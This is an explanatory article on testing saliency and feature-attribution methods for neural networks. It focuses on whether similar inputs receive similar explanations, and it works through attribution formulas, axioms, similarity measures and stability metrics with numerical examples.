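# Sanity checks for saliency explanations: do similar inputs receive similar explanations?

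## What is a saliency explanation, and why does it need testing?

A saliency explanation is a set of scores meant to show how much each part of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. The model is typically a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units connected by weights learned in training. An image classifier, for example, takes a photograph and computes a raw score, or logit, for each class of object, then converts these scores into probabilities. An explanation method takes the model and one input and returns an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one per input feature. An image's features are its pixels, and a heatmap of the attribution over them is called a saliency map. Developers use saliency maps to debug models, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis.

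Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the forecast is 115,000. Judged by the weights, 1.05 and 10, the second investment matters more, because an extra dollar there adds almost ten times as much. Judged by weight times amount, which gives 105,000 and 10,000, the first matters more. (The paper misprints the second product as 1,000, but the two must add up to 115,000.) Both are reasonable attributions, yet they rank the investments in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind local, because it describes the response to a tiny change, and the second global, because it describes what a feature contributed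 compared with its absence.

Absence needs a definition, and many methods supply one through a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. The best-known example is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define for an input $x$ and baseline $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big(p(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha, \qquad p(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\,x .$$

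The formula averages the slope $\partial_i f$ of the model's output $f$ with respect to feature $i$ along a straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$), then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. In a linear model the slope is the weight $w_i$ everywhere, so the attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. With a baseline of zero, the two investments get 105,000 and 10,000. With a baseline of half of each investment, they get 52,500 and 5,000, which add up to 57,500, the difference between the forecasts at the input and at this baseline. This adding-up property is called completeness.

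*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the linear result as $(x - x')\,w/2$, which violates completeness because the attributions add up to only half of the change in output. This small error comes from an extra $\alpha$ in the integrand, since the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is one half. It doesn't affect the paper's experiments, because a constant factor doesn't change the ranking of features.

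### The methods that recur

A real network's slope varies from point to point, and methods differ mainly in how they handle this. In their July 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey sort the methods into four families.

The largest family of methods works backwards from the output. The plain gradient method scores each input feature $x_i$ by the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$, often as an absolute value, and gradient times input uses $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. SmoothGrad averages the attributions of many noisy copies of the input, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E(x + g_j)$, where $E$ is any explanation method and each $g_j$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass through ReLUs, the units in many networks that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at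 every ReLU that output zero for the given input. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it therefore cannot show evidence against a class.

Grad-CAM takes the gradient only as far back as the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$ and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Guided Backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

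Two other members of the family send back shares of the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the score itself and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\epsilon + \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\; r_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ times its weight into unit $j$, $r_j$ is the share that unit $j$ already holds, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. DeepLIFT does the same with differences: it divides the change in score since the baseline in proportion to each unit's own change. The resemblance to gradients is closer than it looks. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version of LRP coincides with gradient times input when ReLUs are the network's only nonlinear units.

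Integrated gradients is one of the path methods, which add up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. Perturbation methods don't need slopes. Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of pixels, with a baseline value and measures the drop in score, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$. LIME runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the input and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

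SHAP, from the fourth family, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Start with every feature absent and restore them one at a time in random order. A feature's score is the average change in output at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\pi$ runs over all orderings, $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features restored before $i$, and $v$ is the model's output with only the listed features present. An exact answer takes $2^d$ evaluations, so beyond about 20 features practitioners sample.

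On a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give the same scores. Multiplying two features is enough to make some of them disagree. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, again with a zero baseline, gradient times input and occlusion give each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature one half. If the baseline is $(1, 0)$ instead, integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input.

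Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that a user may not notice making: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from that reference, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass backwards. Two methods that differ on these choices measure different things, so we can learn little about the model from their disagreement. Such disagreement is common. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, who found that the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same features was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings).

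### Why there is usually no right answer to check against

For most models, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers can't test an attribution by comparing it with the right answer. Wang and colleagues point out that an input with $d$ features has $d$ unknown scores but only one prediction for them to explain, so infinitely many attributions fit. Researchers can get around this in special cases. For instance, they can plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top.

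One way to test a saliency explanation is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the network's output falls. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything the network was trained on, and the output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method.

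They responded by proposing axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, including completeness. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, even if their internals differ. Sensitivity(a) requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any feature the function ignores. The gradient method violates Sensitivity(a). For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at the input is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from baseline to input, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, and multiplies that average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 to recover the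 full change of 1.

Sarpong and Commey tabulate which methods satisfy which axioms. "Conditional" means that the answer depends on the architecture, the rule or the variant.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | conditional | conditional | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes |
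| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| LRP | yes | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | conditional |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | no | yes | conditional | yes |
| LIME | conditional | yes | conditional | yes |
| SHAP (sampled by regression) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

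The last column lists implementation invariance as "conditional" for LRP and DeepLIFT, which is a milder judgment than the older literature gives. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that both methods violate this property, because the chain rule that makes gradients independent of a network's internals fails for the finite differences these methods use. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats this claim. The two positions are compatible if "conditional" means that the property holds for some architectures but not in general.

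Axioms rule out some explanations but do not determine which one is correct. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that completeness, Sensitivity(b) and linearity (the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions) force the attribution $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ on any linear model. They regard this as too restrictive, and say that the field has no consensus on what makes an explanation correct. The axioms also leave the baseline open, and the product example shows that changing the baseline can completely change the attributions.

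### Plausible pictures and sanity checks

With no known correct map to compare against, people tend to judge saliency maps by eye, and they find a map convincing if it highlights the bird in a picture of a bird. They are checking the map against their own idea of what matters, which may differ from what the model used. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A correct map for that model would highlight the snow and look wrong to a viewer who expected it to highlight the animal.

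In a subtler case, Ancona and colleagues compared two methods on a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, while occlusion gave a more scattered map. The first map makes more sense to a person, because a zero is defined by its empty centre. But when they deleted pixels in order of score, occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, and integrated gradients' order had a larger effect only after about 20 pixels. The heatmaps alone could not have shown that occlusion had found the pixels that mattered most individually and integrated gradients those that mattered together.

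Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector doesn't use any model, but its output closely resembles the maps from some saliency methods, and the edges often fall on the object the classifier identified.

A sanity check is an alternative to judging explanations by eye. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the input, model or data that leave its output unchanged. If a task needs the explanation to respond to one of these changes, the method is unfit for that task. For example, someone debugging a network needs maps that depend on what the network has learned, so they can't use a method whose maps stay the same when the network's weights are scrambled. A method can also be unfit because its explanations change when the task needs them to stay the same, as when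 a clinician compares two nearly identical scans.

A sanity check can only rule out a saliency method, because a bad method can also pass. A method that returned the same scores for every input would pass any test of whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, but it would explain nothing. Failing a check also rules out a method only for the task in question. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map that ignores a network's learned weights might still reveal something about the network's architecture.

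### Three meanings of "sensitivity"

The literature uses "sensitivity" for several of these properties, not all of them desirable. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), it means how far an attribution moves when the input moves slightly. A clearer name is input sensitivity, and an attribution with little of it is stable. Less is usually better, but the same paper warns that reducing it too far leads to the constant explanation just described. When Adebayo and colleagues call a method sensitive, they mean that its attributions change when the model's weights or training labels change. This is model dependence, and lacking it counts against a method.

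The axioms Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b) use "sensitivity" in a third sense. They compare an input with a baseline that may be far away, and a method either satisfies them or doesn't. The flat function above shows that these senses are independent. Its gradient attribution is 0 at both $x = 2$ and $x = 2.01$, so the attribution is perfectly stable there but violates Sensitivity(a).

Other papers use the term differently. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use "Sensitivity" to mean only part (b). Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, use it as another name for completeness. Ancona and colleagues define Sensitivity-n, which holds when the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output when those $n$ are removed together.

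### Comparing two attributions

Every check on how an explanation changes ends with a decision about how different two attributions are. Most checks use one or more of four measures. For example, the attribution $A = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ for a four-pixel image can be compared with three others: $B$ swaps neighbouring scores, $C$ doubles every score, and $D$ flips the sign of the first and third.

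| Compared with $A$ | Euclidean distance | Spearman correlation | Top-2 intersection | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B = (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2)$ | 0.20 | 0.6 | 2 of 2 | 0.60 |
| $C = (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ | 0.55 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 0.64 |
| $D = (-0.4, 0.3, -0.2, 0.1)$ | 0.89 | −0.4 | 1 of 2 | 0.11 |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares their ranks. Without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. In $B$ every rank is off by one, which gives $1 - 24/60 = 0.6$. Top-k intersection counts how many of the $k$ highest-scoring features the two attributions share. Structural similarity, a measure from image processing, compares the mean, the spread and the pattern of two images inside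 small windows:

$$\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{ab}}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma^2$ a variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The table treats the four pixels as a single window and leaves out the small constants that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. On a full-sized image the measure averages over many windows, so it also registers where the scores lie, which the other three ignore.

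$B$ is the closest attribution to $A$ by distance, but $C$ is the closest by rank. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, divide each attribution by its total before comparing, which makes $A$ and $C$ identical. The overlap in top features also depends on $k$. $A$ and $B$ have the same top two features in opposite order, so they overlap fully at $k=2$ and not at all at $k=1$. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports the overlap as a fraction and sets negative rank correlations to zero, which would change the −0.4 for $D$ to 0.

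Taking absolute values, as is done for many saliency maps, has a larger effect. It makes $D$ identical to $A$ on all four measures, even though half of the evidence in $D$ has the opposite sign. Adebayo and colleagues therefore report Spearman correlation both with and without the signs. They also compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise to see what scores unrelated maps receive. Structural similarity and both versions of Spearman correlation averaged within 0.001 of zero.

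Shared zeros can raise a score well above that floor. The attributions $(0.6, 0.4, 0, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0.6, 0, 0)$ rank their only two active features in opposite orders, but their Spearman correlation is 0.78 because their zeros are in the same positions. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found in *A Note about* that two random positive lists correlate at more than 0.8 when they share zeros in half their positions. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero regardless of the network, and nearly 80 per cent of a typical image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, is black. Sundararajan and Taly recommend computing the correlation only over pixels that differ from the baseline.

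## Why should similar inputs receive similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that if a small change to an input barely changes the model's prediction, the explanation should barely change too. They apply this requirement only to inputs that are close together, because a model may well rely on different features in two unrelated photographs. They give two arguments for the requirement.

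The first reason is that someone who looks at a saliency map usually wants to know how the model handles inputs like the one being explained, so the explanation has to hold for nearby inputs too. If it does, explaining each of those inputs separately should give roughly the same result. If the results differ more than that, the original explanation was valid only at a single point and may have given us a false sense of understanding.

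The second argument is about prediction. People can use some explanations as small models in their own right, to work out what the large model would do if the input changed a little. The gradient $g$ at an input $x_0$, for example, gives the linear stand-in

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + g\cdot(x - x_0).$$

If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, the linear approximation built from the gradient at $x_0$ has an error of at most $Lr^2/2$ at distance $r$. At a distance of 0.1, this bound is 0.01 for $L = 2$ but 1 for $L = 200$. A stable gradient therefore guarantees a good approximation near $x_0$. This guarantee relies on the gradient matching the model's slope at $x_0$. An attribution that doesn't fit the model at $x_0$ won't fit it nearby either, even if the attribution is stable.

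The idea is slightly older than these arguments. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls it explanation continuity, and also assumes that the model's output is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues still use the name in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). They test for continuity in explanations of a model's uncertainty, and compare only inputs on which that uncertainty is nearly equal.

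### Two scans, one diagnosis

Ghorbani and colleagues describe how an unstable explanation could cause trouble in a hospital. A model correctly classifies a pathology image as malignant, and the saliency map highlights one section of the tissue. The clinician examines that section, perhaps takes a biopsy there, and looks for similar features in other patients. Suppose the model also correctly classifies a second image as malignant, and this image looks identical to the first, but its map highlights a different section. The clinician then no longer knows where to take the biopsy. An attacker could cause this shift on purpose, and it would be hard to notice because the diagnosis stays the same. Cina, Repetto and colleagues also warn that unstable explanations may lead to misdiagnosis or inappropriate treatment.

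Unlike the first two arguments, this example relies on the premise that similar phenomena have similar explanations. The clinician is using the map to learn about the tissue, and the tumour is in the same place in both images. Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that we expect the premise to hold except in a few chaotic systems. If an explanation changes drastically with a tiny change in the data, we have reason to doubt that it reflects a real pattern in the world. Hancox-Li also notes that every measurement has finite precision. A second scan of the same tissue would differ slightly from the first, and if that difference is enough to move the highlighted region, the map partly reflects noise in the scanner.

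### The larger of two inputs

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* illustrates continuity with a simple function, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the larger of its two inputs. Its output is 1.01 at both of the neighbouring inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). The table gives four attributions, with a baseline of zero where the method needs one. The last column shows the distance between the attributions at the two inputs, divided by the distance between the inputs.

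| Method | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (1.00, 1.01) | Ratio of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 101 |
| Shapley values | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1 |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 |

The gradient flips completely because small changes affect the output only through the larger coordinate. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs get closer together. Reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it to 1,000. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because its path from (0, 0) stays on one side of the line where the coordinates are equal.

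Shapley values barely change when the two input values are swapped. At (1.01, 1.00), if we restore the first input first, it adds 1.01 and the second then adds nothing. If we restore the second input first, it adds 1.00 and the first then adds 0.01. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Swapping the input values swaps these scores, so each changes by only 0.01.

All four rows describe the function correctly, but they measure different things. Occlusion gives tiny scores because removing one input hardly lowers the output when the other is almost as large. The gradient shows which input would change the output if changed slightly. This switches when one input overtakes the other, so the jump in the gradient is not an error. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly say that each map in their experiments correctly measures the network's response to tiny changes to its own input.

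None of the questions is clearly the best one to ask. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which returns the smaller of two inputs. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit for the output of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. They wrote that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective", even though one of the two methods was their own.

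The example also shows why the two arguments for stability are separate, because a stable explanation can't always stand in for the model near the input. The gradient at (1.01, 1.00) predicts changes in the output exactly until the second input overtakes the first. If the second input rises by 0.11, the gradient predicts no change, but the output rises by 0.10. The Shapley values are far more stable but less accurate close to the input. Dividing the first input's Shapley value by the input's size gives a weight of about 0.5, so if that input rises by 0.10, the predicted rise in the output is only 0.05, while the actual rise is 0.10.

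Stability doesn't settle which scores are right, either. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* found that a variant of LRP, which passes shares back only along positive weights, changes smoothly where the gradient jumps. The network in that example computes the larger input as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

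and working through the rule by hand gives exactly the Shapley values. But for non-negative inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is the same function. On that network the same rule gives (0.01, 1.00) and (0, 1.01). The ratio of change is again 1, yet the second input now gets nearly all the credit from a function that treats both inputs alike.

Here, two equally stable explanations of one function contradict each other. This is a problem for the claim in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, meaning those that accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Stability may still be useful evidence of faithfulness in practice.

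### Does the same answer mean the same reasoning?

A jump in an explanation counts against the explanation method only if the model processed the two inputs in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that researchers often take this for granted, and named the premise the Prediction Assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. One such pair would disprove faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a vast number of pairs. But the disproof holds only if the assumption does, and the larger-of-two function violates it, because its output is the same for both inputs even though a different one of the two numbers determines it each time.

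Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) give a starker example in *ExSum*. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, and the first test in theirs is whether the second feature is below 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may test entirely different features. A correct explanation would have to differ between them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stability "generally conflicts with correctness", which is too strong. The gradient of a linear model is both correct and stable, and so are the Shapley values above. The conflict arises when the model's behaviour changes abruptly and the explanation is meant to show that behaviour at a single point.

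In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether small changes to a sentence can make a model reach the same verdict from different words. Their model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Its first stage selects about 20 per cent of the words, and its second stage sees only those, so the words it used are known without an explanation method. The researchers replaced up to 10 per cent of the words in each sentence with synonyms, searching for replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the verdict. For 31.8 per cent of the sentences, they found a version in which the new selection had no word in common with the old one, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they allowed 20 per cent of the words to change, the figure rose to 50.5 per cent.

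This shows that a model can assign the same label to two nearly identical sentences based on entirely different words, but ordinary models may do so less often. The researchers searched for the worst case. Their model also had to select a few words and discard the rest, so a slight change in how it scored the words could replace the whole selection. They required only that the label stay the same, which is a weak condition when there are just two labels because, as Ju and colleagues note, a model that reasoned at random would repeat its label half the time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's stricter condition, that the prediction should barely change, rules out some of these cases but not all, as the larger-of-two function shows.

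### It depends what the explanation is for

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise a version of this objection themselves. An image classifier might rely partly on the object and partly on background noise. The object matters in every image, but the noisy pixels that matter differ from one image to the next. They think there is probably no absolute answer to whether the explanation should include those pixels, because it depends on what the explanation is for.

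Someone debugging the classifier may want to trace an output back to exactly what produced it, including noisy pixels. The premise that an explanation should stay constant around the input fails for this purpose. A sudden change in what the model relies on may be the bug the developer is looking for, and a method that smoothed over the change would hide it. The stand-in argument suits debugging better, because a gradient predicts the model's response to small changes for as long as the model keeps behaving in the same way, and a jump in the gradient shows where that behavior changes.

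Someone who wants to know which features the model uses consistently should ignore the noisy pixels. For this purpose the explanation describes a neighbourhood, so the premise that it should stay roughly constant there still holds. It holds even without the Prediction Assumption, because two inputs that lie close together share most of their neighbours, and summaries of their neighbourhoods should nearly agree even if the model's reasoning switches between them. For example, averaging the gradient of the larger-of-two function over a disc of radius 0.1 around each input gives about (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), which reduces the ratio of change from 100 to about 9. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that such explanations may need to be more stable than the model itself.

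Averaging the gradient makes it a less accurate approximation of how the function behaves near the input. At (1.01, 1.00), a small increase in the first input raises the output by the same amount, but the averaged gradient predicts only 55 per cent of that rise.

The clinician belongs mostly with the second group. Suppose the pathology model scores two suspicious regions and outputs the higher score, like the larger-of-two function. A gradient map would highlight whichever region scored slightly higher, so a small change in the image could switch the highlighted region. Both maps would be right about the model, but a map that showed both regions would be more useful to someone choosing where to take a biopsy. The clinician also needs the model to rely on signs of the disease, which stable maps can't guarantee. The classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves could have perfectly stable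 maps that highlighted the snow instead of the animal.

Hancox-Li accepts that stability matters only as far as we want to find real patterns in the world, but argues that debugging sometimes requires it. Unstable explanations may be enough to check that a model's outputs follow from its mathematics. But developers also use explanations to improve a model, for instance to decide which features to build or what data to collect next, and then they need to know which patterns are real.

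Other writers also say the choice of test should depend on how the explanation will be used. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) proposes identifying the properties a given context requires and testing explanations for those. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds that researchers need to justify their choice of faithfulness measure, because the measures in use are not equivalent. Stability isn't always required. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) requires different methods to agree when they explain the same prediction, and mentions similar explanations for similar inputs only as a possible extension.

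## How is sensitivity to similar inputs measured?

Most measures of input sensitivity follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a neighbourhood around the input $x$, usually every input within some radius.
2. Pick neighbours from it, either at random or by searching for those that change the explanation most.
3. Discard any neighbour for which the model makes a different prediction.
4. Run the explanation method on each remaining neighbour.
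5. Compare each new attribution with the original.
6. Report the largest difference, or the average.

Researchers often skip the third step, checking the model's predictions, so an explanation may change simply because the model changed its answer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were interested in changes too subtle to alter the prediction much, but their formula covers every input in the neighbourhood, whatever the model predicts for it. Captum, a software library of explanation tools, doesn't check the predictions either. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) applies a stricter filter and compares only inputs with nearly equal logits for the predicted class.

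The last step matters because a good average can hide one similar input with a very different explanation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) therefore recommends also looking at the maximum, particularly when the stakes are high.

### The largest ratio and the largest change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input, and look for the neighbour that makes this ratio largest. For an explanation method $E$, their local Lipschitz estimate is

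$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0 < \|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(y) - E(x)\|_2}{\|y - x\|_2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is Euclidean length and $\epsilon$ is the radius. The paper prints "argmax" instead of "max", but argmax would return the worst neighbour rather than its ratio.

The maximum ratio is hard to find because, for most explanation methods, a search can't use the ratio's gradient to move towards neighbours with higher ratios, and it has to compute a new explanation for every neighbour it tries. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a rough statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour.

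Small artificial changes make little sense for some data. The COMPAS dataset, for example, consists of categories, and nothing lies a tenth of the way from one category to another. For such data, the paper takes the maximum over a set $X$ of real examples:

$$\tilde L_X(x) = \max_{y \in X,\; 0 < \|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|E(y) - E(x)\|_2}{\|y - x\|_2}.$$

This version needs no search, since a computer can check all of the roughly 600 COMPAS test examples. But it can't score an input that has no other example within the radius, and it misses any instability between the examples.

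Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|E(y) - E(x)\|.$$

Average-sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation over a sample of similar inputs. Both measures are still used. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that read documents, estimates them by adding random noise to each type of input separately.

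The ratio limits max-sensitivity. If the ratio never exceeds 5 within a radius of 0.1, the attribution can't change by more than 0.5. But max-sensitivity can be small even when the ratio is very large.

### A rectified linear unit near zero

The simplest example is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, explained by its gradient. The gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. An input slightly below zero is very close to some positive inputs, but its attribution differs from theirs by 1.

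| Input | Largest ratio within 0.1 | Max-sensitivity at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| −0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

As with the larger-of-two function, the ratio grows without bound as the two points approach each other, but max-sensitivity stays at 1. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity, which is finite whenever the attributions are bounded. The ratio is also easy to misread, because a rise from 20 to 1,000 means that the input is closer to the jump, while the jump stays the same size.

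Max-sensitivity has the opposite weakness, because it can't distinguish a jump from a steady change. The function $f(x) = 5x^2$ has the gradient $10x$, which changes smoothly. At $x = 0$ and a radius of 0.1, its max-sensitivity is 1, the same as for the ReLU. We have to shrink the radius to tell them apart. At a radius of 0.01, the smooth function's score falls to 0.1, while the ReLU's score at −0.001 is still 1.

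*What Makes a Good Explanation?* makes the general point that a limit on max-sensitivity doesn't require the explanation to be continuous, while a limit on the ratio requires two explanations to converge as their inputs do. It adds that a strict limit on the ratio makes explanations insensitive to every small change, including changes that alter the model's prediction.

### The settings behind a score

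How far an input can move within a given radius depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, a radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, that allows a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8, which is 28 times what a Euclidean radius of 0.1 allows. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limit each feature separately like this because it makes the search easier, but they still divide the change in the explanation by the Euclidean distance between the inputs.

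A search can also miss the neighbour whose explanation differs most. For the ReLU at $x = -0.099$, only neighbours between 0 and 0.001 have a different gradient, and they make up 0.5 per cent of the interval within 0.1 of the input. Ten random neighbours have a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The chance is 22 per cent for 50 neighbours, the number Yeh and colleagues use, and 63 per cent for 200. The true max-sensitivity is 1, but a search that misses these neighbours gives 0, which would mean perfect stability.

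The result can depend on the software's default settings. Captum samples 10 neighbours within an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.02, so from −0.099 it can't reach the jump. Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, samples 200 with noise bounded at 0.2, so it will almost certainly find the jump.

Unequal search effort can bias a comparison between methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, which would make LIME and SHAP look more stable. The difference in search effort therefore can't explain why the paper found perturbation methods less stable than gradient-based ones.

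### Putting attributions on the same scale

Doubling every attribution doubles both the ratio and max-sensitivity, although the explanation is no less stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their ratio unitless and say that no single value is ideal, so they use it only to compare methods, but even that comparison depends on units. If we store pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and enlarge the radius to match, the ratio for the gradient shrinks by a factor of 65,025, while the ratio for gradient times input shrinks by a factor of only 255. This change alone can reverse which method looks more stable.

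Researchers usually rescale the attributions, but each method has side effects. For example, a unit may have a slope of 0.01 below zero and 1 above it. Yeh and colleagues scale each attribution to length 1 before comparing. With a single feature, both slopes become 1 and the jump disappears. Captum divides the change by the length of the original attribution. The score is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99, if the original input is just below zero, but only 0.99 if it is just above. The scores for the same two inputs therefore differ by a factor of 100, depending on which one we explain first.

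Rescaling also makes published scores hard to compare. Yeh and colleagues describe scaling each attribution to length 1, so two attributions can be at most 2 apart. Their main text gives the gradient method an average max-sensitivity of 0.56 on MNIST, but an appendix table gives 2.32 for the same method and dataset, which is too high to have come from the scaling they describe.

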